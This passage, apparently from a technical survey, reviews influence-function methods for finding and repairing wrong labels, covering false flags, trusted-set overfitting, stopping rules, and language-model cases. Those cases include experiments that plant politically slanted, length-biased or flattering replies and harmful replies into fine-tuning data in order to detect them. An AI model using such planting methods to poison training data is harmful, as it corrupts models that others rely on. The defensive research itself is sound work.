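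On the clean data, relabelling 71 examples lowered the loss from 0.0245 to 0.0207, while relabelling 530 raised it to 0.0903. With half or more of the labels flipped, the loose threshold was the best of the three. The best threshold therefore depends on how noisy the labels are, which the developer usually doesn't know. It also changes as the loop cleans the data, so a threshold that worked in round one may be too loose by round four.

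Most of the 71 labels were probably right, so a developer who watches only the loss would not notice that the dataset had got worse.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* counts false flags more directly. Confident learning flagged suspect labels in ten well-known test sets, and five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item. The workers rejected the original label for 51% of flagged items on average across the datasets, though the figure varied widely between them.

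| Test set | Flagged labels checked | Original label upheld | Majority agreed on the suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 85 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 275 | 221 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2,235 | 1,650 | 318 |
| ImageNet photographs | 5,440 | 2,524 | 1,428 |
| IMDB film reviews | 1,310 | 585 | 173 |
| 20news messages | 93 | 11 | 22 |

For the remaining items, the workers reached no majority, or thought that both labels applied or neither did. Software that accepted every suggestion for CIFAR-10 would have corrected 18 labels and replaced 221 correct ones with wrong ones. The false flags included a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a runway seen from an aeroplane's cockpit, which are correctly labelled but unusual examples of their classes.

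Standard comparisons of detectors don't count the right labels that relabelling makes wrong. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) assumes that every detected error eventually gets its true label, though it acknowledges that relabelling in practice can add new errors. It argues that these errors would affect all detectors proportionally and leave their ranking unchanged. That seems doubtful for automatic relabelling, because the more right labels a detector flags, the more the software can change to wrong ones.

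### Fitting a small trusted set too closely

Even when every trusted label is correct, the loop can change correct training labels, because a small trusted set differs by chance from the data it was drawn from. Kong and colleagues varied the number of trusted examples on the same MNIST task, with 40% of the training labels flipped. Before relabelling, the loss was about 0.53 on the trusted examples and 0.52 on the test set.

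| Trusted examples | Trusted loss after RDIA | Test loss after RDIA | Test loss after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.068 | 0.343 | 0.493 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.208 | 0.387 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.140 | 0.278 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.085 | 0.241 |

With 100 trusted examples, the test loss after relabelling was five times the trusted loss. As the trusted set grew, the test loss fell by three quarters, but the trusted loss hardly changed. By the trusted loss alone, 500 examples look slightly better than 1,000. Relabelling improved the model at every size, so a small trusted set was still useful here, but the loss on it was a poor measure of the result.

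This gap appeared after one round of relabelling. Later rounds would trace from the same examples, and each could fit more of their peculiarities. Nobody seems to have measured how the gap grows from round to round.

Benchmarks offer only indirect evidence about the effects of reusing a held-out set. Researchers have compared models on ImageNet's validation images for years, and when a group collected new images by the same protocol, every model's accuracy fell. But the new images may have been harder. Choosing between finished models is also a much weaker form of reuse than editing training labels until the model classifies particular held-out items correctly.

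Drawing fresh trusted items for each round would help, but checked labels are scarce. A developer with 1,000 of them could use only 200 in each of five rounds. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, a round with 200 gave a test loss of 0.208, against 0.085 for a round with all 1,000, so the later rounds would have to cut the loss by more than half to match that single round. As a compromise, G-BAIR draws its trusted items at random from a larger pool in each round.

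### What one wrong trusted label can do

Suppose we fit y = bx to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), whose labels are all correct, and get a slope of 1. The only trusted item should be (2, 2), but a typing error has made it (2, −2), so the prediction at x = 2 appears to be 4 too high. Changing the label of the training point at x by Δ moves that prediction by 2xΔ/30. The fourth point therefore needs the smallest change, −4 × 30/8 = −15. This changes its correct label from 4 to −11 and the slope from 1 to −1, so the model predicts the wrong sign for every nonzero input.

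If DUTI met its conditions exactly, it would change all four correct labels, and the result would look perfectly consistent. The retrained model must also predict all the new training labels, and the only labels that fit a slope of −1 are −1, −2, −3 and −4.

The ordinary influence function does better, but only because the model happens to fit every training label exactly, so all the gradients are zero and no example counts as harmful. If the labels had slight measurement errors, the function would flag whichever points lay above the line.

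More trusted items help if the loop uses all of them. With nine correct copies of (2, 2) beside the wrong one, the slope that minimises the total trusted loss is 0.8, so the error is much smaller. A loop that traces only from the model's mistakes would still start from the one wrong item, because the model gets the other nine right. DUTI's confidence weights could make a doubtful trusted label count for less, but Zhang and colleagues set them all to 100 in their experiments.

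The problem gets worse as the model improves. Say a trusted set has 1,000 items, ten of them mislabelled, and the model disagrees with all ten labels. If the model is also wrong on 5% of the other items, about one in six traced errors comes from a bad trusted label. Once it is wrong on only 1% of the others, about half do.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that wrong labels in real image datasets are concentrated among the images that classifiers misclassify. According to one human relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. That share rose to 28% among the images that ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified, and to 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison misclassified. On CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of the test labels disagree with the most common human answer, but images with those labels made up about half of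 the few that all the most accurate classifiers misclassified.

Those classifiers are far better than most models a developer would want to repair, and a carefully checked trusted set should have fewer errors than ImageNet. Still, the trusted items that a good model gets wrong are the ones most likely to be mislabelled, and tracing starts from them.

### How reliable are checked labels?

Estimates of the error rate in benchmark test sets have tended to rise as people check more carefully. For ImageNet's validation set, the 2021 study found that about 6% of the labels were wrong, a lower bound because people checked only the flagged images. The two relabellings that Guo used give 11.1% and 15.7%. They agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so two careful checks of the same trusted set could leave rather different errors in it when the loop starts.

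Other kinds of data have similar problems. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that about 10.5% of the labels in a widely used collection of scanned documents are wrong. In tests of language models, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set of human preferences between chatbot replies. One language model confirmed 191 errors, but all three models consulted agreed on only 38.

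When the same labelling errors occur in the training and test data, a good repair can lower the test score. A model that scores 98.8% on RVL-CDIP must be reproducing most of the test set's wrong labels. If a loop corrected the same errors in the training set, the retrained model would give more correct answers but score lower. A developer who stopped the loop or undid a round because of the lower score would keep wrong labels in the training set.

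One precaution is to have a person recheck the trusted items whose labels differ from the model's predictions before the procedure traces them. In the example with 1,000 items, this takes only about 60 checks in the first round and fewer later. Rechecking won't find wrong trusted labels that match the model's predictions, but the procedure doesn't trace those.

Replacing the person with AI models is riskier. Guo used two vision-language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check labels, and counted a label as wrong when both models flagged it. On ImageNet images selected because classifiers had failed on them, the pair found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels they flagged were wrong. But on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs from the web, they found only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had identified.

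### Rare examples that look like noise

Like a mislabelled example, a rare but correct one is hard for the model to predict and pulls the model away from the pattern in most other examples. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* warns that most detectors are therefore more likely to flag minority classes, whose few examples are often the most useful. *LEMoN* (2024), which presents a detector for mislabelled images and captions, makes the same point about rare concepts, dialects and minority groups. It advises developers to pass flagged items to experts instead of deleting them automatically.

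In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) used the resemblance to look for correctly labelled examples that contradict a misleading pattern, so that a biased model could learn from them. In one of their datasets, the task was to tell young faces from old ones, but most of the young faces were women and most of the old ones were men.

Ordinary self-influence was poor at finding these exceptions, with a precision mostly below 25% across four kinds of dataset. Jung and colleagues explain that an exception still looks like its class. A seagull photographed in a desert has a seagull's features, which a fully trained model uses, whereas a mislabelled image has no features that support its label. This is fairly encouraging for a repair loop, since it suggests that self-influence from a fully trained model can partly separate exceptions from mislabelled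 examples.

Jung and colleagues found far more of the exceptions when they computed the scores after only five passes over the data, using a loss that favours easily learned examples. At that stage the model relies mainly on the misleading pattern. Boys and very elderly women got some of the highest scores in the face dataset. A loop that treated high scores as signs of wrong labels would have relabelled the boys "old".

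Early scoring helps to catch wrong labels before a network memorises them, but it also flags more correct ones. Li and colleagues applied their audit to CIFAR-100 with its original labels and flagged 9.0% of the examples after two passes, but 1.0% after 40. Some of those flags will have been correct, since nearly 6% of CIFAR-100's test labels are wrong. Even so, early scoring seems better suited to a very noisy dataset than to a fairly clean one.

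Requiring several training runs to agree may not protect rare examples either, because a correct example that contradicts a strong pattern will stand out in every run. Agreement filters out examples that rank highly in a single run by chance. When Jung and colleagues kept only the examples that three runs with different starting parameters all ranked highly, their selection of exceptions became 16% more precise on average.

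### Strict thresholds and small budgets

RDIA's results support using strict thresholds. The strictest setting changed only six labels on the clean data, yet with 20% of labels flipped it lowered the loss from 0.2567 to 0.0443, most of the possible improvement. It also achieved most of the improvement at the two higher noise levels. Being strict lost fairly little of the improvement because the labels with the highest scores caused most of the harm.

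Choosing the threshold is harder without a table like that. The survey of detection methods describes assigning an invented extra class to some random training examples and seeing what scores these certainly wrong labels receive. This works only if real errors behave like the invented ones, and systematic errors probably won't.

A threshold can also come with a formal target. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) defines the false labelling rate as the expected share of wrong labels among those that software assigns. If *R* is the number of labels assigned and *V* the number of those that are wrong, the rate is

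E[V / max(R, 1)].

The false labelling rate averages the share of wrong labels across runs, whereas E[V]/E[R] pools the labels from all runs. If software assigns one wrong label in half of its runs and 99 correct labels in the other half, the pooled figure is 1% but the false labelling rate is 50%. The difference matters in a loop's late rounds, when few labels change and most of those changes may be mistakes. A guarantee on the false labelling rate also needs checked examples that resemble the ones being relabelled, but the procedure selects unusual examples to flag.

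A change budget limits the damage even if the threshold is wrong. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* reports that removing 7,598 of 870,514 apps was harmless, while removing 264,694, almost a third of the dataset, clearly hurt the model. The paper also points out that changing under 1% of the labels could hardly move an overall score anyway. A small budget therefore makes a bad round harder to notice.

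### Limits for each class or group

A developer can also cap the share of labels changed in each class per round. With a 2% cap, a class of 100 examples could lose at most two in a round, however suspicious its examples looked. The survey describes related methods that select trusted examples class by class or put the scores of different classes on a common scale.

*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) tests a version that trains a separate model for each group of people. In its synthetic data, the majority group makes up 70% of the examples, and positive cases in the minority group are often labelled negative. A single classifier for everyone tended to repeat that bias. Separate models found wrong labels more accurately in every scenario, especially in the disadvantaged group. The developer has to know which groups matter and who belongs to them, and each group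 must be large enough to train a model.

Caps work badly when the errors are concentrated in one class. In the digit experiment of *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, every wrong label was a 9 marked as a 4, and these made up about 17% of the images labelled 4. A 2% cap would have allowed roughly 140 changes in the first round, when about 1,190 were needed. A cap is probably most useful as an alarm that pauses the loop when a class reaches it, until a person has checked a sample.

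### Human checks on a sample

Some flagged examples need human judgement because no threshold separates the difficult but correct ones from the wrong ones. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) ranked handwritten lines by how far a model's transcription differed from the given one. Difficult but correct lines ranked between the clean lines and the wrong ones, with some overlap with the wrong ones, so the framework includes a human check.

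Checking a random sample of a round's changes can also show whether the round improved the labels. If a person checks 60 changes and finds no spoiled labels, the share spoiled among all the round's changes is probably below 5%, because if 5% were spoiled, a sample of 60 would include none of them less than one time in twenty.

That calculation assumes the person decided in advance to check 60. In practice, people look at the results as they come in and stop when they seem good enough, which makes an ordinary margin of error too optimistic. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, offer a method whose margin stays valid whenever the checking stops. It works as follows:

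1. Group the records by their given label and by details such as the camera that took the picture.
2. Use the checks so far to predict how often each group's labels are wrong.
3. Choose the next record at random, favouring large groups whose errors are hard to predict.
4. Weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that the favoured groups don't bias the estimate.
5. Update the range of plausible error rates, and stop when it is narrow enough.

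On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, a typical run needed 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee needed 4,021.

Lin and colleagues also show why a single error rate may not be enough. Their data had a biodiversity score of 8.16 with the original labels and 4.94 with the corrected ones, because some errors added rare species that weren't there. Their method can estimate such a score directly. For a repair loop, a precision of two percentage points is too coarse to judge a round that changes 1% of the labels, so it makes more sense to sample the changed labels.

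### Stopping on data the loop has not used

The developer can't use the trusted loss to decide when to stop the loop, since RDIA's trusted loss stayed near 0.05 while the test loss varied fourfold. The final test set can't be used for this either, so a sound stopping rule needs a fourth set of checked examples, used only to compare rounds. After each round, the developer measures the model on this stopping set and saves a copy of the labels. Once the results stop improving, the developer goes back to the labels from the best round.

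Reusing the stopping set still causes some bias, though less than tracing from it would. Suppose ten rounds each produce a model that is 90% accurate, and the models' results on 300 items vary independently. The best-scoring model will look, on average, about 2.7 percentage points better than it is. Models from successive rounds make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias should be smaller, and the final test set will show how large it is.

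The bigger difficulty is detecting a small change. Suppose a round corrects eight of the model's mistakes on 1,000 stopping items and adds three new ones, for a net gain of five. If the round had no real effect, 11 changed answers would still split at least that unevenly about 23% of the time by chance. Comparing every fifth round would make a real change easier to detect, but a few bad rounds might run before anyone noticed.

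A random stopping set may also contain only a few rare examples, so the average result can improve while results for a small group get worse. The developer could add more checked examples from these groups and report each group's results separately. If people will reuse the dataset, the rule should also require a human to check the changed labels, because RDIA's 71 changes would have passed any test based on loss.

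Such stopping rules are standard in ordinary model training, but none of the influence-guided studies described here tested one on data the loop had not used. The argument for a separate stopping set therefore relies on RDIA's gap between trusted and test loss, and on general statistical reasoning.

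## Does the procedure work for language models and human feedback?

G-BAIR runs the whole procedure on language models, but uses them as classifiers that choose between two labels. Most language models generate text instead, which changes nearly every step.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers adapt a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, often on prompts paired with replies that it should imitate. The reply takes the place of the label, and its loss is a sum over its tokens:

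−Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens).

A reply can contain both good and wrong sentences, and most prompts have many acceptable replies. The procedure can't fix a bad reply by changing a class label, so a person or a model has to write a new one.

The mistake being traced can also be a general behaviour, such as flattery or a willingness to help with crimes. A developer can collect examples of good behaviour and look for training examples that raise the loss on them, or collect examples of the bad behaviour and look for training examples that lower the loss on those. In the second case, harmful training examples have scores of the opposite sign.

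Human-preference data are closer to ordinary classification. A person reads a prompt *x* with two replies and marks the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to give each reply *y* a score r(x, y), and the developer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly. If y⁺ is the reply the person preferred and y⁻ the other, the reward model's loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

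where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. An example is corrupt if the person marked the worse reply, and the only possible replacement label is the opposite choice.

### Making the scores affordable

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient of each training example has 8 billion entries. Low-rank adapters reduce this number. The developer freezes the original parameters and trains only a small correction to each large matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction reduces the number of trained parameters from 16.8 million to about 131,000.

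Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, built a reward model this way from Llama-3-8B, which left 42 million trainable parameters. A single gradient still took up 160 megabytes, and 100,000 of them would have needed 15.6 terabytes. They compressed each gradient in three steps:

1. Shuffle its entries.
2. Multiply each entry by +1 or −1, chosen at random. Every gradient gets the same shuffle and the same signs.
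3. Divide the entries into 65,536 equal bins and add up each bin.

Computing an influence score requires the dot product of two gradients, Σ xᵢyᵢ. The dot product of the compressed versions contains the same terms, plus unwanted terms xᵢyⱼ from entries that share a bin. The random signs make the unwanted terms as likely to be negative as positive, so they cancel on average. After compression, 100,000 gradients fit into 24 gigabytes.

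The inverse Hessian needs a shortcut too. Min and colleagues used a method called DataInf, which treats the Hessian as an average of simple matrices, one per training example. It inverts each of these and averages the results:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) Σ (I − vvᵀ/(λ + vᵀv)),

where *v* is an example's gradient and λ is the damping constant. The scores then require only products of gradients. Averaging the inverses is not the same as inverting the average, though. The average of 1/1 and 1/4 is 0.625, while 1 divided by the average of 1 and 4 is 0.4.

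For 100,000 examples, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and scoring took another 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. A repair loop would have to repeat the 11-hour gradient computation in every round.

Researchers disagree about whether the curvature is worth computing. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* that the plain product of two gradients can work better in deep networks, where estimates of the inverse Hessian are often unstable. They trained a small network on 200 artificial points, 20 of them mislabelled. The plain product separated the mislabelled points from the others, but the full influence formula did not. They warn that the plain product can fail if the model is undertrained.

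*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of tracing methods for language models, found by contrast that DataInf and EK-FAC (a Kronecker-factored method like those described earlier) outperformed the plain product in searches for toxic and biased training examples. Gradient length may explain part of the difference, since the benchmark cites earlier evidence that cosine similarity, which ignores length, is more stable than the plain product for language models.

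### What do influential texts contain?

Deleting a text because of a high score makes sense only if the score reflects the behaviour in question. *Under the Influence* tested whether scores do this on GPT-2-type models, which are small by current standards, using training sets of up to 5.6 billion tokens. It compared a model trained on a whole training set with one trained on the same set without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. It kept only the test sentences that the first model handled correctly and the second did not. The first model presumably learned to handle these from the removed sentences, so a good tracing method should rank the removed sentences near the top.

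Success varied widely by property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the same construction. The highest share for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" was 30%. For facts, it was 35% in a collection of openly licensed texts and 26% in Wikipedia.

Many of the other sentences were related to the test case. For example, a model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". For facts in Wikipedia, such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The authors attribute the fragments' high ranking to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

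K-FAC was the most consistent of the three scoring methods, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. However, BM25, an ordinary keyword search, found the reflexive pronouns perfectly, so a developer may not need influence scores to find a pattern that a few words can identify.

Even perfect tracing might not be enough to remove a behaviour. Removing the sentences behind the facts lowered accuracy on facts that the training data supported only from 18.8% to 15.1% in the openly licensed texts, and from 20.5% to 17.3% in Wikipedia. The true effect on the targeted facts was probably larger, because some relevant sentences probably slipped through the filter and removing names also made some other questions easier. Still, a language model can learn the same thing from many scattered texts, so a loop that removes a few of them may change very little.

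For a developer who wants to trace a wrong reply, the most useful finding may be that comparing correct and incorrect sentences improved tracing for reflexives and for words like "anymore". Scores based only on the correct sentence were not enough. Subtracting a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version ("the boy hurt herself") from its influence on the correct one worked better. In a repair loop, the trusted reply and the model's own bad reply could form such a pair.

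Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, which should make tracing easier. Panda and colleagues, whose f-INE method allows for random variation in training, added 50 replies with a negative slant on a politician to LIMA, a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 examples. They did the same for abortion, and Llama-3.1-8B became noticeably more negative about both subjects. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted replies about the politician. The figure was 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, and would be 20% by chance. Even so, roughly six in seven of the examples in f-INE's top fifth would have been harmless.

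Ranking examples by influence score is also safer than flagging only those with harmful scores. Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, scored the fine-tuning data for a tutor of ten African languages and found every example helpful. The scores would sum to zero at a minimum of the training loss, so these must come from a model that could still improve on its training data. At that stage, even a reply with a factual error may help by teaching the model the language or the format. A loop that flagged only harmful scores would therefore find nothing to repair in this dataset, however many errors it contained.

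### Wrong choices in preference data

Min and colleagues introduced two kinds of systematic error into a public dataset in which people had marked the more helpful of two replies. Each test used 15,000 comparisons. In the first, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer reply, and the trusted set contained 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter one. In the second, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more flattering reply, as rated by two language models, and the trusted set contained 171 comparisons in which people had preferred the less flattering one.

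Influence scores ranked a flipped label above an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Ranking by the reward model's confidence in each label, which is equivalent to ranking by its loss, did so 62% and 59% of the time. Influence and loss did about equally well in earlier comparisons, but those used random errors. This result is therefore some of the best evidence that a trusted set helps with systematic errors, although the comparison didn't include loss measured early in training.

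Most flags would still be wrong. A threshold that catches 80% of the labels flipped for length would also flag 34% of the other labels, so only about one flag in seven would mark a planted error. Some of the remaining flags would mark mistakes by the original annotators.

Influence scores also detected errors better than GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, two language models from 2024. With the same share of false alarms as GPT-4o, they found 5.3% more of the length errors and 14.8% more of the flattery errors. But Min and colleagues showed the language models three examples and asked only which reply was more helpful and honest. Naming the suspected bias in the question or using newer models would have made the test stronger.

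The results depended heavily on the choice of trusted examples. When these were comparisons in which people had preferred the *longer* reply, the success rate for length errors fell from 80% to 20%, far worse than guessing. Trusted examples from a different preference dataset gave 62%. As few as 50 well-chosen examples were enough, but the developer has to suspect a particular bias before collecting them.

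To look for errors in the original labels, four people, including two of the authors, rechecked comparisons without seeing the existing choice.

| Comparisons checked | Original choice wrong | Original choice right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random from the same data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most suspect for flattery | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 at random from the same data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

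The scores find suspicious comparisons, but flipping the 100 most suspect length labels would have corrected 47 and spoiled 38. It makes more sense to have people review those labels.

Min and colleagues also tried automatically flipping labels in the data with planted length errors, then retrained the reward model once. The table shows how often the model's choices matched people's.

| Share of training labels flipped by the procedure | People preferred the shorter reply | People preferred the longer reply |
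|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| 3.28% | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| 6.56% | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| None, and no errors planted | 58.5% | 41.8% |

They describe the gain in the middle column as substantial and the loss in the last column as relatively small. But the comparisons in the middle column are the trusted set that guided the flips, so some gain there was to be expected. Weighting the two columns by their number of comparisons gives an overall accuracy of 47% before the flips and 49% after the largest number of flips, while guessing would give 50%. Even the model trained on the original labels reached only 49%, so it is hard to learn much from this experiment about the quality of the repair.

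After the largest number of flips, the reward model chose the shorter reply 64% of the time when people preferred it and 62% of the time when they preferred the longer one. The procedure seems mainly to have taught the model to prefer short replies, whether or not they were better. The trusted set could not reveal this overcorrection, because the shorter reply was always the right answer in that set.

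The results for flattery are more encouraging. With the largest number of flips, the model chose correctly in 225 of 321 comparisons, up from 206. The 321 consist of the comparisons that guided the flips and 150 others in which people had preferred the more flattering reply. Accuracy on those 150 fell from 74% to 68%.

Another option is to correct the labeller's rule rather than individual labels. In a simulation, Min and colleagues scored each reply for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, weighted these scores differently when choosing between replies. Bob labelled 8,218 pairs and agreed with Alice on about 73% of them. The software traced the reward model's errors on 432 pairs labelled by Alice, then adjusted Bob's weights to separate his helpful choices from his harmful ones. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the reward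 model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. The simulation assumes that both people would give a reply the same four scores, which real labellers might not. The approach is still attractive for systematic errors, because correcting one rule can fix thousands of labels.

### Filtering unsafe examples

Training on harmful replies can lead a model to answer requests that it should refuse. When a fine-tuning set contains only a few such replies, removing them is often the simplest repair, since very little data is lost. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, mixed 97 harmful replies into a set of about 41,800 examples.

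Tracing directly from the model's harmful replies worked poorly when these were long. Most of the tokens in a harmful reply are ordinary words. Each token that carries the harm has a larger gradient, but the ordinary ones greatly outnumber them, so the combined gradient resembles that of many harmless examples. Pan and colleagues dealt with this as follows:

1. Run a safety classifier over the training set to find likely harmful examples, which gave fewer than 200 candidates.
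2. Have people remove the false alarms.
3. Score every training example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the combined gradient of the confirmed examples.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain.

The method detected harmful replies with up to 7.5% higher average precision than the best existing detectors. In a test on gender bias, where the model's outputs were short enough to trace directly, the improvement was up to 44.1%. Models retrained on the filtered data were safer in all the experiments. But the two test sets for harmful replies had only 30 and 20 prompts, so a single prompt changes the measured rate of harmful answers by three to five percentage points.

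For long replies, the tracing starts from training examples that people have already confirmed as harmful, so in effect it searches for more examples like them. It could easily miss a kind of harm that the safety classifier doesn't detect.

*DATE-LM* reports similar results after removing the 30 training examples that each method ranked as most unsafe and retraining. Influence-type methods improved safety more than strong alternatives did. On one set of harmful requests, they also beat every other detector, but only when the training data contained no examples of the model safely refusing such requests.

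A filter is likely to flag some of the refusals by mistake because they respond to the same kinds of prompt as the harmful replies. Removing them could do more damage than removing ordinary examples because refusals make a model safer, as Pan and colleagues note. A developer should therefore count how many refusals the filter removes.

### Replacing replies over several rounds

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, repeat the cycle of changing data and retraining, but without influence scores. They start from replies written by unreliable people or small models, and assume that even an unreliable judge can often tell which of two replies is better. Each round works as follows:

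1. Split the training set into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new replies to the prompts in the other half, which it never trained on.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new reply with the current one.
4. Replace the current reply if the new one wins, but replace no more than 15% of all replies per round. If too many win, keep the replacements about which the judge is most confident.
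5. Fine-tune a new model from the original pretrained one on the updated set.

The usual approach is to train the model directly on such comparisons. Ye and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common technique of this kind. In one test, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote the original solutions to school mathematics problems, and another model of the same size judged the replacements. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model that learned from them.

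| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing replies | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |

The drop in round four is too small to mean much, but most of the advantage over DPO comes from improvement over several rounds. Ye and colleagues explain that DPO has to stay close to its starting model to avoid fitting the judge's mistakes, which prevents it from unlearning the errors in the original replies. Their method starts each model afresh, so an error can disappear once its source is no longer in the training set.

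The judge was essential. When the software replaced the same share of replies without asking the judge for a comparison, the models got worse on all the tasks. Each model had written replies only to prompts outside its own half of the data, but splitting the data this way was not enough to prevent confirmation bias. The simulated judge had also trained on correct solutions to other problems, an advantage that a real judge might lack.

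In a further test, people had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 replies. One person, asked to explain "random forest", described a natural forest missing from maps. A later participant replaced that reply with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. Over two rounds, the final model again improved more from replacing replies than from DPO. Participants accepted fewer of the model's replies in the second round, either because the remaining human replies were better or because the model's replies had become harder to judge.

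### Language models as relabellers

A language model can also provide the new labels, which costs much less than paying people. Search models are a good test because many of their training labels were never checked by a person. Each training example pairs a query with passages marked relevant or irrelevant, but people have usually read only a few passages per query. Developers treat the rest as irrelevant, even if some of them answer the question.

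In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such passages in a collection of about 680,000 queries. GPT-4o-mini checked the passages marked irrelevant and found problems in about 449,000 queries. GPT-4o, which cost about eight times as much, rechecked those queries and confirmed problems in 356,000 of them, or 52% of the collection. In MS MARCO, the largest dataset, the figure was 67%.

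They then trained two search models once on each of several versions of the data. The next table shows a standard score for the quality of the first ten search results, with a maximum of 1. The seven "new" datasets are those whose training data the models had not seen.

| Training data | E5, 16 datasets | E5, 7 new | Qwen2.5-7B, 16 datasets | Qwen2.5-7B, 7 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.504 | 0.441 |
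| Drop every affected query | 0.506 | 0.423 | – | – |
| Drop only the mislabelled passages | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.502 | 0.433 |
| Mark those passages relevant | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.518 | 0.454 |

Relabelling beat removal in every column. Thakur and colleagues limited the risk of relabelling by never changing a passage's label from relevant to irrelevant, because a person had chosen the relevant labels. They also left out queries with more than seven passages newly labelled relevant, since those queries were probably ambiguous.

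The improvement was modest, and for E5, the smaller model, it came entirely from the seven new datasets. The average over the other nine fell from 0.573 to 0.570. One possible reason is that some of the older test sets also leave relevant passages unmarked, so a model gets no credit for finding them.

Using a stronger relabeller helped a little. With labels from GPT-4o-mini alone, E5 scored 0.514 on all the datasets and 0.437 on the new ones. GPT-4o also agreed better with human judgements on 670 passages. *ARHN* (2026), which relabels search data with open models, found that smaller relabellers changed more labels. Qwen3-8B marked an average of 3.1 passages per query as newly relevant and removed 3.9, while Qwen3-32B marked 1.6 and removed 2.2. The smaller model also produced worse training data. Its extra changes were probably mistakes, such as accepting passages that were only partly relevant,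 so making many corrections doesn't show that a relabeller is thorough.

GPT-4o is a very different system from E5, which has 110 million parameters, so it can add knowledge that E5 lacks and is less likely to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are a greater risk when a developer uses one language model to correct the fine-tuning data for another from the same family. If both are biased toward long or flattering replies, the relabeller will approve the examples that teach this bias, and the second model will fit them well.

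Testing on a benchmark that language models generated can hide the same problem. Thakur and colleagues also report gains on one such benchmark, AIR-Bench, where E5 rose from 0.368 to 0.386. Some of that rise could come from a preference that GPT-4o shares with the models that wrote the benchmark. The gains on the table's benchmark, which people built, are therefore more convincing.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard for such checks. When Min and colleagues compared flattery ratings, the correlation was 0.62 between two researchers and 0.56 between the language models and the researchers. On a question this subjective, a language model may be almost as good a rater as another person, which makes it a useful source of labels. But we can't tell from an average correlation whether it makes the same errors as the trained model.

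### Which steps have researchers combined?

The table lists the steps that each study runs to trace or repair its data.

| Study | Traces with influence scores | Changes the data | Retrains on the result | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Belay and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Min and colleagues, preference labels | Yes | Flips choices | Once | No |
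| Pan and colleagues | Yes | Removes examples | Once | No |
| *DATE-LM* | Yes | Removes examples | Once | No |
| Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt | No | Replaces replies | Every round | Up to four rounds |
| Thakur and colleagues | No | Relabels passages | Once | No |

None of these studies runs all four of the steps that G-BAIR runs on its two-label task. The method of Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt could fairly easily include tracing by using influence scores to decide which replies the judge examines first.

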